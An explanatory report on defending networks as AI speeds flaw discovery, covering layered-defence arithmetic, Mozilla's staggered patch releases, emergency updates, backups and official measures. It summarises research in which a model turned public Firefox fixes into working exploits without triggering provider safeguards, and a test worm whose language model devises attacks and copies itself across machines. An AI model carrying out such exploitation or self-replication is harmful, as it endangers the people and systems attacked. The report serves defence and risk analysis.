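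Sandboxes have done well against human attackers. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, teams attacked Firefox twice in 2025 and neither attack escaped its sandbox, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025). Two attempts are limited evidence, though, even from skilled teams. Mozilla shipped fixes for both exploits 11 hours after the second demonstration, compared with 21 hours the year before.

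Least privilege means giving each program and user only the rights they need. For example, Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that since Firefox 153, browser extensions cannot open files on the user's computer without explicit permission, so a hijacked extension gives an attacker less access. But within a single machine, these limits depend on the operating system's kernel, and GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux exploits got past them. Limits that another machine enforces are more robust. If a patient database refuses requests from a scanner's account, it will still refuse them when an attacker has full control of the scanner.

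The evidence for segmentation comes largely from models. In Faghani's simulation, weakening the connections by 60% helped much less than doubling repair capacity. This may be partly because an attack dies out only when each compromised machine infects, on average, fewer than one other. If each machine would otherwise infect three others before anyone isolates it, weakening the connections by 60% reduces that number to 1.2, and the attack still spreads, while weakening them by 70% reduces it to 0.9, and the attack dies out. A hospital that only partly segments its network could therefore pay for most of the work and get little of the benefit.

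### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose an attacker has to get through two layers, such as the part of a browser that displays web pages and the sandbox around it, and has a 20% chance of having a usable flaw in each. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets through both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, so that anyone who can break one layer can break the other, the figure is 20% and the second layer adds nothing. In general, for a chance *p* in each layer and a correlation ρ, the chance of getting through both is

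*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of only 0.25 doubles the 4% to 8%.

A strong correlation is easy to create by accident. If the hospital's mail filter and scanner use the same library to open pictures, an attacker may be able to take over both with a single file.

Cheap AI discovery can raise *p* for attackers or lower it for defenders who search first:

| Chance of a usable flaw in each layer | Both layers fail, if independent | Both layers fail, if perfectly correlated |
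|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 40% | 16% | 40% |

If a system has two independent layers of defense, doubling an attacker's chance of getting through each one quadruples the chance of getting through both. Likewise, if defenders fix enough flaws to halve the chance at each layer, they cut the combined risk to a quarter.

AI can also make breaches of different layers correlated, even when the layers share no code. Suppose half of all attackers have a strong model that gives them a 40% chance of breaching each layer, and the other half have no chance. The average chance per layer is still 20%, but the attackers with the model get through both layers 16% of the time. The overall rate is therefore 8%, rather than the 4% expected if breaches were independent. An organisation that expects intelligence services to target it should plan for the 16% rate.

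### Mozilla's staggered fixes

Layers can also fail together because a browser maker publishes fixes for both at once. eSecurity Planet reported that Firefox 158 fixed both memory flaws and sandbox escapes. Mozilla adds fixes to its public source code before users can install them, so in the meantime an attacker can look there for hints about both layers.

In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 successfully attacked six Firefox releases, which shows how useful those hints are. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model used only information that was public when each release came out. It had to build a web page that reads a file from the visitor's computer as soon as the page loads. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest attempt took 12. The attacks cost about $1,000 each, but the researchers spent more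 than $100,000 in all, including on preparing a realistic test environment. No provider's safeguards were triggered.

Even after the model could read and change memory inside the browser, Firefox's protections kept it from the target file. For the newest versions, it needed a second, unpublished flaw. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. The second layer therefore made the attack harder, but one cheap model got through both layers. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a better prompt or model.

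Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some flaws that stronger models had found, once the fixes were public. Since February, Mozilla had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, so attackers had many more fixes to study. Mozilla's plan from October has three main parts.

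The first is weekly releases, which were already under way. Mozilla used to ship a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller release in between. In May, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced weekly smaller releases, and *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (Mozilla, 2026) announced major versions every two weeks from 1 September. If fixes become ready at random times, shortening the interval between releases from two weeks to one cuts the average wait from seven days to three and a half. Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026).

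Mozilla has also gone back to withholding regression tests until the fix has shipped. A regression test checks that an old flaw has not come back, and it often contains an input that triggers the flaw. Mozilla used to withhold all such tests, but its developer guide, *Fixing Security Bugs*, later relaxed the rule because AI tools had often made the precaution not worth the effort. Developers then had to withhold a test only if the flaw was unusually hard to trigger or to recognise from the fix. Withholding tests also makes things harder for other projects that reuse Firefox's code, because they have to adopt the fix without the test.

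The new idea is to publish fixes for different layers at different times. Suppose each layer has a public but unshipped fix on one day in five. Attackers then have hints about both layers on 20% of days if Mozilla always publishes the fixes together, on 4% if the timing is random, and on none if Mozilla keeps the two periods apart. An attacker with a hint about one layer would then have to find a flaw in the other without help, in code that Mozilla has already searched with the best available models.

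Staggering works only while the gaps are short, because if each layer had an unshipped fix more than half the time, some overlap would be unavoidable. Staggering also protects only people who update promptly, since anyone three weeks behind is missing published fixes for both layers. It would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from finding the second flaw by itself. It might also delay some finished fixes, although Antipov reports that Mozilla does not want it to slow repairs. Mozilla has not announced when it will start.

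Keeping source code secret would not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 complete exploit chains from 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. The model also built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shortening the time before release, and staggering the publication of fixes for flaws that work together. Cornelißen adds that routers and phones are a particular worry, since their updates often take weeks or months.

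### Shipping a fix in an emergency

A weekly release is too slow when attackers are already using a flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, surveys how large software makers repair a few urgent flaws faster than their normal process allows. Silvanovich works at Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-finders, and divides an ordinary update into six stages:

1. triage, in which the maker confirms the report and assigns it to a developer
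2. writing and reviewing the patch
3. testing
4. review by partners, such as mobile networks
5. delivery to users
6. activation, which often means a restart

In an emergency, makers can usually get through the first two stages quickly, and agreements with partners tend to have exceptions for urgent updates. Testing and delivery delay most makers more. Many devices check for updates only at fixed intervals, so one that checks daily may start downloading a day late. Pushing the update to every device is faster but needs more infrastructure. People also put off restarting their devices.

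Phone makers could skip most of the testing, but a bad update can leave a phone unable to start or to receive a corrected update. They therefore often release updates to a few users first, which limits the damage but delays everyone else's protection. Suppose an untested update for ten million phones has a 1% chance of disabling one phone in 100, so that it disables 1,000 phones on average. A two-day trial that catches nine out of ten such faults would save an average of 900 phones. If a hacked phone is as bad as a disabled one, the trial is worthwhile as long as attackers would take over fewer than 450 phones a day during the delay. Above that rate, the maker should release the update to everyone at once. A broken app does much less harm than a broken phone because users can install the next version, so app makers can justify skipping the trial at a lower rate of attack.

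Feature flags, which are switches in a program that the maker can change from a server, avoid part of this trade-off. In 2019, Apple used one to turn off group calls in FaceTime after people discovered that callers could eavesdrop. The maker can test the program with the switch in both positions long before it is needed, and changing it requires sending very little data. If an app that uses the image library had a switch for the new picture format, its maker could disable the format within hours. Users would be unable to view those pictures for a while, but the rest of the app would still work.

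Meta has gone further by building two versions of its video-call library into one program. If the new version turns out to be faulty, Meta can switch users back to the old one, which makes it less risky to ship updates quickly. Silvanovich suggests that a maker could also include two different libraries that do the same job, and switch to the second if attackers exploit the first. The alternatives would then be truly independent, but the maker would have to test and maintain both. These switches only help with flaws in the parts of a program that have them, so makers have to decide in advance which parts are likely to cause trouble.

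### A worm that adapts to each machine

Emergency fixes worked well against older computer worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of exploits, so machines with the right patches were safe from it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test worm without a fixed set of exploits. Instead, an open-weight language model, small enough to run on one graphics processor, examines each target and devises an attack for it. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model there. On weaker devices, it sends its queries to a machine that already has the model.

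The researchers released the worm in an isolated virtual network of 33 Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices, which they had seeded with weaknesses common in company networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help. On average, the worm:

- correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities
- gained high-level access to 23.1 machines
- copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network

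The worm produced up to seven generations of copies. The paper gives the share of the network that the worm exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives the higher figure.

The experiment does not show how far such a worm would get in a well-maintained network, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. The weaknesses were also of known kinds, not zero-days. Three of the vulnerabilities became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm exploited them by reading public security notices. This ability makes slow patching more dangerous. But the worm spread to only about three machines a day, whereas WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands within days. The small network may have limited the worm's speed, and the researchers left out improvements that would have helped it hide.

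Guan and colleagues leave defences to further research, so their study is better evidence of the threat than of how to stop it. They suggest detecting such worms, using the worm's own methods to find and repair weaknesses first, and isolating parts of the network from one another. The worm's design gives some reason to favour isolation. Patching any one flaw closes only one of many routes, and an AI company cannot block a model that runs on stolen machines. But a worm on a smart device cannot get new attacks if the device cannot connect to a machine with the model, so isolation hinders the worm's planning as well as its spread. Least privilege should also help, because the worm has to turn its first foothold into full control before it copies itself.

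### Recovery

Backups matter when other defenses have failed and an attacker has destroyed or encrypted the data. In 2017, the NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in damage and wiped almost every server that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk rebuilt the rest from it. If an intruder can reach a backup with the same password as the original, both are likely to be lost.

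Backups also have to go back to before the intrusion. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, half of the intruders went unnoticed in the network for more than 11 days. A hospital that keeps only a week of nightly copies could find the intruder's changes in all of them. If it restores the old software without repairing or isolating the flaw, the attacker can use the same picture file again.

Testing shows how long recovery would take. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 computers and 20 technicians, and each computer takes one technician two hours to restore. Restoring them all would take 25 eight-hour days. If a drill revealed this, the hospital might automate the work or decide which 100 computers to restore first. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, official advice for Northern Ireland, likewise recommends a tested response plan. Backups let the hospital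 restore its patient records, but the criminal would still have a copy of any stolen data.

### Official measures

On 1 May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency expects AI to uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession, forcing companies and governments to update at speed. The NCSC recommends installing updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It also says that patching alone is not enough, and asks software makers to adopt memory safety and containment technologies such as CHERI, a processor design that restricts which memory each part of a program can use. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, the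 NCSC also advises organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and replace systems that no longer get updates.

Australia's signals intelligence agency gave similar advice and was blunter about the time available. It said it is "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors will lag many months behind the best models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The advice is sensible, but the organisations least able to follow it were already behind on patching.

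The United States has tried to coordinate the work through a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury to form it with other agencies, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It aims to reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders prioritised information about threats and repairs, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating at launch, with open-source providers taking part. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that key questions were still open two weeks after the launch.

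Fewer duplicates would save maintainers time but would not give them more people to write and review fixes. A central collection of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for spies, so its benefits depend on how well the government protects it.

From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. This applies to products already on sale, so the maker of the home router with the 2019 image library would have to report attacks on it. But the Act generally requires security updates only for products that reach the market from 11 December 2027, so it would not require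 the maker to fix the router. Medical devices, such as the hospital's scanner, fall under separate rules.

### Who can afford it

A second layer of defence costs about the same for a small organisation as for one with far more to lose. If an independent layer cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 20% to 4%, and a break-in would cost a large hospital $5 million, the layer saves the hospital an average of $800,000 a year. For a clinic that would lose $200,000, it saves $32,000, which may not pay for someone to run it. If the layers' failures are moderately correlated, as in the earlier example, the clinic saves only $24,000. Small organisations will therefore get most of their protection from measures that somebody else runs, such as automatic updates and hosted services. This makes them dependent on a few large providers, whose mistakes affect many organisations at once.

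Equipment that nobody can update needs external protection. The hospital can put its scanner behind a device that filters traffic and still gets updates. A household usually has nothing in front of its router, so the only real remedy is to replace the router, and the owner may not know it needs replacing. Protective devices also have software flaws, so adding one is worthwhile only if it stops more attacks than it lets in. The attackers who exploited PHP in October got in through firewalls.

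Some people distrust the idea of resilience because security companies use it to sell products and software makers can use it to pass the cost of their flaws on to customers. The suspicion is reasonable. The NCSC's demand that makers adopt safer designs partly addresses the shifting of costs, and buyers can respond to sales claims by asking for results they can check in a drill. A hospital can test a claim like "We restored the patient database from an offline copy in six hours last March" for itself, but it can't test "our platform makes you resilient".
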